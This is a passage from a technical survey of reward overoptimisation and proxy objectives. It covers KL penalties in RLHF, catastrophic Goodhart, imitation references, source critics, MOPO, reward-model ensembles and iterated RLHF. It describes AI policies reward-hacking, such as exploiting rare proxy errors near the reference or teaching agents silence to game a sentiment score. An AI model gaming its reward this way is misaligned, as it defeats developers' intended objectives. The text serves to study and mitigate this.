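At β = 2 the penalty helps. Smooth merging becomes more than twice as common because it is common under the reference and the harmful policies are rare. No fixed weight on the earlier critic could select smooth merging. At β = 1 the exponential factor outweighs the rarity of the harmful policies. The average proxy rises steadily down the table, so an engineer who sees only the proxy and the KL divergence cannot tell that the intended value peaked somewhere above β = 1.

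### Overoptimisation curves

The same rise and fall appears in real language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, whose labels would have cost too much. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

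The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the proxy model. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is e times as large, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their scores peaked higher and later. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

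*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods such as DPO, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping training early would have. At any distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The algorithm they used, PPO, also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent versions, so it may already have had some of the penalty's effect.

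### How far current training still uses it

The penalty is still typical in RLHF, where the reward model is learned and has errors the policy can exploit. It is much less common in training on math and programming problems, where a program can check the answer. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of reasoning models (2025), lists several projects that dropped it, including DAPO and MiMo, and two that kept it, Light-R1 and Logic-RL.

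One reason to drop the KL penalty is that it can hold back learning. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a small penalty (β = 0.001) pulled a partly trained model back toward its reference. The KL divergence fell almost to zero, and scores on a mathematics competition barely improved after that. The developers set β to zero for the models they released. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

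Removing the KL penalty is not always safe. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), models trained from scratch on rare rewards got worse over time without one, though the penalty there was toward the policy that generated the latest training data. A program that checks answers can also be an imperfect proxy. *ARMOR* (2026) addresses a late stage of training in which the reward keeps rising while accuracy on separate validation problems collapses.

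Other developers keep a penalty but move the reference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, note that leading open models show little consensus on such basic choices. They proved that a fixed reference can make training extremely slow. In their example, the starting model gives a best response at least one time in six. Training first makes good but inferior responses more common, which raises the average reward but makes the best response exponentially rare, so the model gets almost no signal to learn from. A penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this, because it has to be weak to allow a near-optimal policy. Replacing the reference with the latest policy at regular intervals does prevent it, at least in the simplified class of models that the proofs cover.

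These resets weaken the link to the original reference. If each stage reaches its best policy, k stages at weight β multiply the reference probabilities by e^(k·r/β), the same as a single stage at weight β/k. Four stages at β = 2 would produce the policy in the last row of the driving table, where the cars block the ramp on 84% of trips. In practice the two can give different results, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resets worked better in RLHF than lowering β. But the KL divergence from the latest reference no longer measures how far the policy has moved in total.

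### Errors with heavy tails

A policy can also exploit the proxy while staying very close to the reference. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. Whether the KL penalty works depends on how often the reference policy produces responses with very large errors.

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Formally, for every t > 0:

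e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

Power laws, which describe many financial losses, are heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Suppose the reference gives some worthless response with probability one in a million, and the proxy mistakenly gives it a reward of 10,000. A new policy gives it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. The KL divergence has one part for this response and one for all the others:

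0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082

The policy can raise the average proxy reward by about 100 with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the reference policy. The penalty outweighs this gain only if β is above roughly 1,200. At that weight, a response that is truly 5 points better than another would gain only 0.4% in relative odds, so the policy would learn almost nothing useful.

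The next table shows why the tail matters. The probability of an error above x is x^(−1.5) in the heavy-tailed rows, as in the example, and e^(−x) in the light-tailed row.

| Tail | Mistaken reward | Reference probability | New probability | Rise in average proxy | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 100 | 0.08 |
| Heavy | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01% | 100 | 0.001 |
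| Light | 10,000 | e^(−10,000) | 1% | 100 | 100 |

When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get the same gain in proxy reward with less KL divergence by seeking rarer and larger errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. They construct such a policy by choosing a threshold t and raising the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for a fixed c. This adds about c to the average reward, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. If the heavy tail comes from the error and not from the true value, the average true value of these policies ends up no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure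 stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The formula for the best policy also fails here, because Z is infinite at every β and no policy maximises the penalised score. The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist near the reference, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow without limit, which might allow the true value to rise as well.

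The penalty works when V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. The average true value of the best policy then grows without limit as β approaches zero. For example, when V and X are independent normal variables with equal variance, on average half of any unusually high proxy reward is true value.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true value V is normally distributed and the proxy is right on average for every value of V, but large errors occur when V is between −1 and 1, and only then. Selecting for a very high proxy reward then selects for large errors, and the average true value tends to 0. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that dependence is less harmful when the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. In an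 example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is small, optimising the proxy drove the goal to its minimum.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates, but the highest score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The chat model was so unlikely to write the highest-scoring sequence that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

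This is reassuring about the two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors without proving it. It also doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation in reward models of the same general kind. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and true value are dependent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

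Clipping the proxy reward to a limited range can sometimes rule out heavy tails, but it can distort the goal when extreme values are real, as with a trading program's profits and losses. Another option is to use a different measure of distance from the reference policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a limit on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can charge far more than KL divergence for making rare outputs common, keeps the proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails.

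### When the reference is an imitation

The reference policy is often a model trained to imitate the people who wrote its training text. Developers might trust those people, but they can only measure how far a policy is from the model. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the model but arbitrarily far from how those people would act.

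Suppose the trusted people never take a certain harmful action and the imitation takes it with probability one in a million. Training an imitation minimises KL(trusted‖imitation), which here is about 0.000001 nats, so the imitation looks nearly perfect. A new policy that takes the action 1% of the time is 0.08 nats from the imitation, as in the earlier calculation, but its divergence from the trusted people is infinite because they never take the action. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is at most the sum of their distances to any third point.

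More data would make the imitation more accurate, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this helps very little in new situations. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program length. Any program that predicts human behaviour well can be changed to start maximising reward the first time some simple event happens. If the change takes Δ extra bits, the new program starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data can separate them. A policy that switches to maximising reward after the event therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues.

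In this setting, a larger training set helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. The complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. A fixed penalty weight β was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, but with a higher β the agent never started to learn. The researchers instead gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

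The agents learned to say nothing. A silent student received a neutral score of 0.5, and after a few empty turns Mixtral predicted more of them. The agents therefore used much of their KL budget early, then stayed silent with little additional divergence. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's teaching better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations, although the same budget allowed less KL divergence per token. Average KL divergence per token can therefore be low even when behaviour has changed completely.

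This evidence comes from six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. It supports the claim that optimisation amplifies simple behaviour that an imitation has not ruled out, but it does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitation as the reference policy. It keeps a set of models that are all plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models assign an action probabilities of 10%, 4% and 0%, the action gets 0%. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

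If the set contains an exact model of the trusted people, this imitation never gives an action more probability than they do, so a policy within b nats of the imitation is also within b nats of the people. The chance of asking for help falls toward zero over time. However, nobody knows how to compute the imitation for large models. The researchers suggest that several separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

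### What the penalty guarantees, and early stopping

The KL penalty's one absolute guarantee is that a policy with finite KL divergence from the reference never produces an output to which the reference gives zero probability. Neural networks normally give every output some probability, so this guarantee rarely applies to them directly.

The guarantee only loosely limits how much more common rare outputs can become. A divergence of 1 nat allows an event with a reference probability of one in a million to reach about 10%. At that divergence, an event is certain to stay below 1% only if its reference probability is below about 10⁻⁴⁶.

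Limiting the KL divergence also limits total harm. If every output's intended value lies within a range of width R, Pinsker's inequality implies that the policy's average intended value cannot fall more than R · √(KL/2) below the reference's. At 0.08 nats, the loss is at most a fifth of the range. At 2 nats, the bound equals the whole range, so it is uninformative for budgets like the 10 and 20 nats in the teaching experiment. Engineers can estimate the KL divergence without measuring the intended objective, but they have to establish separately that the reference is acceptable and that no single output can do unlimited harm.

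How far the best policy moves from the reference depends on the proxy reward as well as β. The best policy has to score at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most its gain in proxy reward divided by β. This bound is useful only if the possible gain has a known limit.

Early stopping, which ends training after a set number of steps, is simpler than a KL penalty because it does not require running a reference model. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so stopping halfway produces about a quarter of the divergence. In their tests, the penalty had no advantage over stopping early at the same divergence. By contrast, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given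 divergence but may require more training steps.

The two methods differ most when the optimiser changes. A step limit that was safe for one optimiser may let a faster one move the policy too far, whereas the optimal policy under the penalty depends only on the reference, the reward and β. With either method, someone has to decide how far the policy should move from the reference. They can't use the proxy to decide this, because it keeps rising after the intended value has peaked. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold model. Without one, engineers would have to collect human judgements of outputs at several distances from the reference and stop before those judgements get worse.

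## Critics that mark where the proxy is unreliable

Chemists looking for a better molecule often start with a table of molecules that a laboratory has already measured. They train a neural network on the table to predict any molecule's score, then use an optimiser to search for the molecule with the highest prediction. Researchers call this offline model-based optimisation because nobody measures new molecules during the search. The network, which serves as a fixed proxy objective, predicts well for molecules like those in the table, but the search tends to end at molecules whose scores the network overestimates.

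Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, give the example of designing a water-repelling molecule that is easy to make and has few rings. Only 6.7% of the measured molecules contained a carbon ring. The network's typical error was 4.6 points over all measured molecules, 16.5 for those with at least one ring and 25.5 for those with two or more. An ordinary optimiser proposed a molecule with two rings whose true score was poor.

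### The source critic

Yao and colleagues leave the prediction network alone and add a critic that scores how closely a design resembles the measured ones. The method has six steps:

1. Translate each design into a list of numbers, so that the optimiser can search a continuous space. A second pair of networks, a variational autoencoder, does this for molecules and DNA.
2. Let the optimiser propose a batch of designs.
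3. Train the critic c to make its average score on the measured designs as far as possible above its average on the proposed ones.
4. Choose a penalty weight λ.
5. Let the optimiser propose new designs z with a high value of f(z) − λ · (c̄ − c(z)), where f is the prediction network and c̄ is the critic's average on the measured designs.
6. Choose λ again before each batch, and retrain the critic after every fourth batch.

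Step 3 needs a limit because the critic could otherwise widen the gap forever by multiplying its scores. The Lipschitz limit K allows the scores of two designs to differ by at most K times the distance between them. The largest possible gap, divided by K, is then the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the proposed designs would have to move to become the measured ones. To impose a limit, Yao and colleagues reset any weight in the critic network that leaves the range from −0.01 to 0.01. This ensures that some limit K exists but doesn't set its value.

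The penalty in step 5 comes from the constraint c̄ − c(z) ≤ 0, which requires every proposed design to score at least as well as the average measured design. This is strict, since some of the measured designs would fail it. But it can still allow designs far from the data. Suppose the measured designs lie between 0 and 1 on a line and the first proposals are at 5. With K = 1, an optimal critic is c(x) = −x. A design at −10 then scores 10, far above the measured average of about −0.5, although it is further from the data than the proposals at 5. The critic learns to reject such designs only after the optimiser has proposed some and step 6 has retrained it.

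To choose λ, which is a multiplier, the method writes it as α/(1 − α) and tries 200 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value, it draws random designs and keeps the one where the slopes of the prediction and the penalty most nearly cancel, as they would at the best design for that λ. It discards α if they don't come close enough to cancelling. Among the remaining values, it picks the α that maximises:

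−(1 − α) · f(z) + α · (c̄ − c(z))

This approximates the search for the lowest upper bound on what a constrained optimiser can achieve. Yao and colleagues prove nothing about its accuracy, and there are reasons to expect errors. For a given λ, the slopes also cancel at the worst design. The formula is the usual dual objective multiplied by 1 − α, which varies with α, so the two can have their maximum at different weights.

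### Results on design tasks

The researchers tested the method on eight tasks, including DNA sequences, a fluorescent protein, a robot's body and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Each optimiser could query the prediction network 2,048 times. They then computed the true score of its top design or its top 128 designs. The table gives average ranks among up to 16 methods, where lower is better.

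| Method | One design tested | 128 designs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation with the critic | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Gradient ascent with the critic | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Best competing method | 5.5 | 4.6 |

The critic helped both optimisers. With one design tested, Bayesian optimisation with the critic had a good average rank because it was consistent, though it came first on only one of the eight tasks. On the molecule task, it proposed a long carbon chain without rings that scored 22.1, compared with 11.3 for the best measured molecule. Its scores on that task varied widely, averaging 21.3 over ten runs with a standard deviation of 33.2. With 128 designs tested, the same optimiser did slightly better without the critic (135.3 against 122.1). A laboratory that can test many designs loses little from a few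 bad ones, so it needs the critic less.

The researchers also tried five constant values of α. None was best on every task, but α = 0.8 had an average rank of 2.4 among the six settings, close to the adaptive method's 1.9. Adapting α avoids the need to know in advance that 0.8 is a good choice.

*Diversity By Design* (Yao, Gee and Bastani, 2025) introduces DynAMO, the successor to this method, because optimisers tend to propose many near-copies of one design. DynAMO adds a KL penalty for diverging from the distribution of measured designs, weighted towards those that scored well. It also applies the critic's limit to the proposed designs on average instead of to each one, so very familiar designs can offset strange ones.

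DynAMO chooses λ by maximising a lower bound on the dual objective:

β · [λ(c̄ − W₀) − average of e^(λc(x) − 1)]

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, W₀ is the allowed gap in average critic score, and both averages are over the weighted set of measured designs. This function of λ is concave, so a simple search finds its maximum, although the dual objective may have its maximum at a different λ. Because the formula uses only the critic's scores, the proxy can be a simulator without gradients, which the 2024 procedure for choosing λ does not allow.

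Tests covered six tasks and six optimisers, with 128 designs each. DynAMO gave the most varied designs with every optimiser. With one form of Bayesian optimisation, diversity was 74.2 points above that of the measured designs, compared with 47.1 for the optimiser alone and 30.0 with the 2024 critic. With the same optimiser, DynAMO's best design scored 20.7 points above the measured designs, about the same as the 2024 critic's 20.8. DynAMO's best design had the highest or joint highest score with five of the six optimisers. Its median design was less competitive, which hardly matters to a laboratory that will test all 128 designs and keep one, but would matter in a system that acts on its outputs untested.

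### Charging for estimated error

A source critic penalises unfamiliar designs even where the proxy is right, whereas an uncertainty penalty grows with the proxy's likely error. In the simplest case, the proxy for a given behaviour differs from that behaviour's intended value by at most u. The proxy minus u then never exceeds the intended value, so an optimiser that maximises the proxy minus u raises a guaranteed minimum for the intended value.

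Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proved a version of this for agents that learn only from recorded data. The agent trains in a simulator learned from the recordings, so its proxy is the return it earns there. MOPO changes the reward for taking action a in state s to:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the error in the simulator's prediction of the next state. If u is at least as large as the real error everywhere, and λ is the discount factor γ times a limit on the size of total future reward, then for every policy:

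real return ≥ penalised return in the simulator

A wrong prediction at one step can inflate the expected return by at most the error times λ, and the penalty subtracts at least that much at each step.

A second result concerns π̂, the policy with the highest penalised return. Let ε(π) be the total estimated error that any other policy π meets in the simulator. Then:

real return of π̂ ≥ penalised return of π̂ ≥ penalised return of π ≥ real return of π − 2λ · ε(π)

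The factor of 2 appears because the simulator may underestimate π's return by up to λ · ε(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. If π is the policy that made the recordings, ε(π) should be small, so MOPO should do at least nearly as well as that policy.

The theoretical weight, λ, can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, total future reward can reach 100, so λ is 99. An estimated error of 0.01 then cancels nearly all of the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues therefore tune λ by hand. For the error estimate, u, they train several simulators that each predict their own margin of error, and use the largest prediction. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees".

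MOPO beat the algorithm it is based on, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 benchmark datasets of simulated walking and running, and had the highest score of any method on six. The exception was a dataset that included expert behaviour, where MOPO scored 23.7, the unpenalised algorithm 56.0 and plain imitation 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance when the data contain it.

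The penalty still allows an agent to leave familiar behaviour when the simulator seems reliable. Given recordings of a simulated cheetah running, MOPO learned to make it jump, with a return of 4,017 compared with 1,809 for the best recording.

### One estimate that is too low

The bound holds only if u is at least as large as the real error for every policy. The four driving policies from earlier sections show what happens when u is too small for one of them. The first set of estimates below meets the requirement for all four policies. The second set is the same except that its estimate for crawling is too small.

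| Policy | Proxy | Intended value | Real error | First estimate | Penalised proxy | Second estimate | Penalised proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Smooth merging | 12 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Crawling past the ramp | 18 | −25 | 43 | 45 | −27 | 5 | 13 |
| Blocking the ramp | 20 | −30 | 50 | 52 | −32 | 52 | −32 |

With the first set, the optimiser selects smooth merging, which has a penalised score of 10 and a real value of 13, so the score is a correct lower bound. With the second set, it selects crawling, which has a penalised score of 13 and a real value of −25, so the bound fails. The other three estimates are still valid, but the optimiser selects crawling because the missing penalty gives it the highest score.

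Yu and colleagues advise a larger λ when u underestimates the error. Doubling the second set of estimates makes the first three policies tie at 8, and any larger multiple selects ordinary driving. No multiple makes smooth merging the sole winner. Restoring the guarantee for crawling would take a multiple of 8.6, which engineers could calculate only if they knew that the real error was 43. They can measure a simulator's error on recorded data, but the estimate matters most for behaviour that the data don't contain.

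### Disagreement among reward models

Engineers who train language models usually estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several reward models, called an ensemble. They lower the reward of any response on which the models disagree. The table compares three ways of combining the models' scores, using invented scores from five models.

| Response | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
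|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models are right | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One model is fooled | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 13 | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| Every model is fooled | 3 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean ranks the second response above the first, and both cautious rules correct this. All three rules rank the third response highest.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules in Gao and colleagues' set-up, where a larger "gold" model stands in for human judges. To imitate human disagreement, they reversed a quarter of the gold model's labels. Their first optimiser picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses. With this optimiser, the final gold score was about 75% higher for an ensemble than for a single reward model, and the plain mean led to overoptimisation but neither cautious rule did. With reinforcement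 learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered performance.

The five models in that study started from the same pretrained network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters by pretraining five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. All 25 resulting reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one model's highest-scoring response was selected from many, models from the same pretraining run also scored it too high, while models from other runs scored it much lower. Ensembles of separately pretrained models therefore worked better. On a summarisation task, the summaries they selected beat the starting model's 90% of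 the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 85.3% for single models.

Even separately pretrained models all shared some mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against such an ensemble, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of the answers people had preferred. Summaries doubled in length, but when the aim was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree near the boundary between good and bad examples but extrapolate in the same way far from the training data. Unlike Coste and colleagues, they found little difference between the mean and the more cautious rules.

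Theory from 2026 explains both the benefit and the limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a growing ensemble leads to the truly best policy if the models' errors average out to zero. If they share a bias, it leads to the best policy for the biased reward. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how many independent models an ensemble is worth. With J models whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ:

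effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

At a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that number above 2. In one test with real reward models, four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. If five models all give a response 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with every model 5 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires an outside measurement. Such a measurement is easy to get for mathematics problems with known answers. For open-ended prompts, they compared two additional reward models that might provide one, and found that the two models' scores were negatively correlated (−0.21).

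In one test on mathematics problems, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem and an ensemble of models chose one. An ensemble of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average. No rule for combining the models' scores was clearly better than the plain mean. Penalizing disagreement gave 10.8% correct answers, against 10.0% for the mean. The language model rarely produced correct answers, so the test could have missed a modest advantage.

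Disagreement penalties are also used outside language models. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a recommender system that trains each reward model on a different part of the data stream, to make their errors less alike, and subtracts a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from their mean. The paper states that bias common to all the models "remains uncorrected". Ensembles also take extra memory and computing time, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model.

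### When the proxy is a single formula

None of this helps directly when the proxy is a formula such as mean traffic speed. Five copies of the formula give the same number, so their disagreement is zero even when the cars block the ramp. Engineers could train five networks to imitate the formula, but the networks' disagreement would measure only uncertainty about the formula's output, not whether the formula is right.

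One way to detect where a proxy is unreliable is to use a source critic, which needs examples of familiar behaviour but no second estimate of the score. Another is inverse reward design, whose candidate rewards can disagree where the proxy is unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it with two sensors that always agreed in the design environment, although the proxy used only one of them. In a new environment, that sensor classified some cells as a target while the other classified them as grass. A robot that followed the proxy went to these cells. The candidate rewards disagreed about them, so a robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognised.

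*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) notes that such a robot can plan for the worst case in each state separately or over a whole route. Planning state by state is more cautious because a different candidate can be the worst at each step.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under a reference policy, and train against the worst of them. They derived a formula for this worst case. With rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, and P the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference:

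true gain over the reference ≥ r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

Here χ² is the χ² divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. For every state and action, it squares the difference between the two frequencies and divides by the reference policy's frequency, then adds up the results. Behaviour that is rare under the reference policy therefore counts heavily. In five environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with a penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues based on the same divergence. This comparison favours their method because it optimises worst-case return, but they also report higher and steadier average reward over a wide range of correlations.

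The bound is valid only if r is right and the policy stays within situations that the reference policy sometimes visits. Engineers can estimate r by measuring the intended objective on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, which is easier than measuring it for every policy the optimiser might find. But the sample can miss rare disasters. In the KL section's example, the reference policy crawls past the ramp or blocks it on only about one trip in 9,000. If each trip counts as a single step, r is 0.86. Of the four policies, always merging smoothly then has the highest bound, at 2.3, while always crawling has a bound of −39. However, a sample of 1,000 trips has about a 90% chance of containing no crawling or blocking. In such a sample, the proxy and the intended value are perfectly correlated, so the estimate of r is 1, the penalty disappears, and the optimiser selects a policy that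 blocks the ramp.

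## Critics trained in competition with the system they correct

Engineers usually train a critic once, on outputs that the system produced before optimisation began. The optimiser then moves the system towards outputs that the critic wasn't trained on. Labelling more of the early outputs does not solve this. Suppose the true value of an output is 4x − x², where x is a feature such as length, and the critic can only learn a straight line. If the early outputs have x between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is about 3x + 0.17, no matter how many of them people label. The true value peaks at x = 2, but the line keeps rising. At x = 4, the critic's score is about 12 and the true value is 0.

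Retraining on the latest outputs corrects the slope. Once the outputs lie between 2 and 3, the best line falls by 1 for each unit of x, so the optimiser moves back towards lower x. When the outputs are spread evenly around 2, the best line is flat and the optimiser has no slope to follow.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if no setting of a reward model reproduces human preferences exactly, the setting that best fits the starting model's responses is generally not the best one for responses the model gives later in training, even with unlimited data. Because new labels are expensive, they reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those whose responses the current model is more likely to produce than the starting model was. If the current model is three times as likely as the starting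 model to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

On a summarisation task, their summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary RLHF, with a larger reward model as the judge. Reweighting may explain only part of this gain. The weights vary widely, so the researchers raised each one to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.01. They also changed the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy, and in a comparison of single runs that change alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement. Reweighting also cannot supply judgements about behaviour missing from the old comparisons.

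Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected new comparisons using a large reward model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, they sampled responses from the latest policy, labelled them, retrained the proxy reward model and optimised the policy again. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every version they tried.

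The best results came from keeping all earlier comparisons and restarting the policy from the original model each round. Policies that continued from the previous round did not recover once they had badly overoptimised, even with a newer reward model, so retraining a critic doesn't necessarily undo what the policy learned from the old one.

### Enlarging photographs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) retrains its critic by design. One network, the generator, makes images, and the critic, called the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Training alternates between the two, so the discriminator learns from the generator's recent images.

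Photograph enlargement is the classic case of combining a discriminator with a fixed proxy. The usual proxy is the squared difference between each pixel of the enlarged picture and the matching pixel of the full-size original, and minimising it produces blur. Suppose a pixel on a striped shirt is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and the small picture doesn't show which. Guessing either colour has an expected squared error of 0.5, while mid-grey always has an error of 0.25. A network that minimises the error will therefore make the stripes grey.

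Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016), in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, added a discriminator to a network that enlarges photographs to four times their width and height. The generator's loss was a measure of error plus 0.001 times a term that is large when the discriminator classifies the picture as artificial. They asked 26 people to rate pictures from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The table shows the average ratings for two test sets, of 5 and 14 pictures, beside the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). PSNR is higher when pixel error is lower, and a drop of 3 decibels means the squared error has doubled.

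| Training loss | PSNR, 5 pictures | Rating | PSNR, 14 pictures | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 32.05 | 3.37 | 28.49 | 2.98 |
| Pixel error and discriminator | 30.64 | 3.77 | 26.92 | 3.43 |
| Feature error and discriminator | 29.40 | 3.58 | 26.02 | 3.72 |
| None (original photograph) | – | 4.32 | – | 4.32 |

Adding the discriminator to the pixel error raised ratings by 0.40 and 0.45 points, but it also increased squared error by about 40%. The pictures were still rather smooth, and a few had small artefacts, which Ledig and colleagues attribute to competition between the pixel-error and discriminator terms.

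The last trained version, SRGAN, replaces the pixel error with a comparison of features from an image-recognition network, so its ratings reflect a new proxy as well as the added critic. On a further 100 photographs, people rated it 3.56, against 2.29 for the version trained on pixel error alone and 4.46 for the originals. Of these systems, the one with the highest PSNR received the lowest ratings.

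### What realism costs

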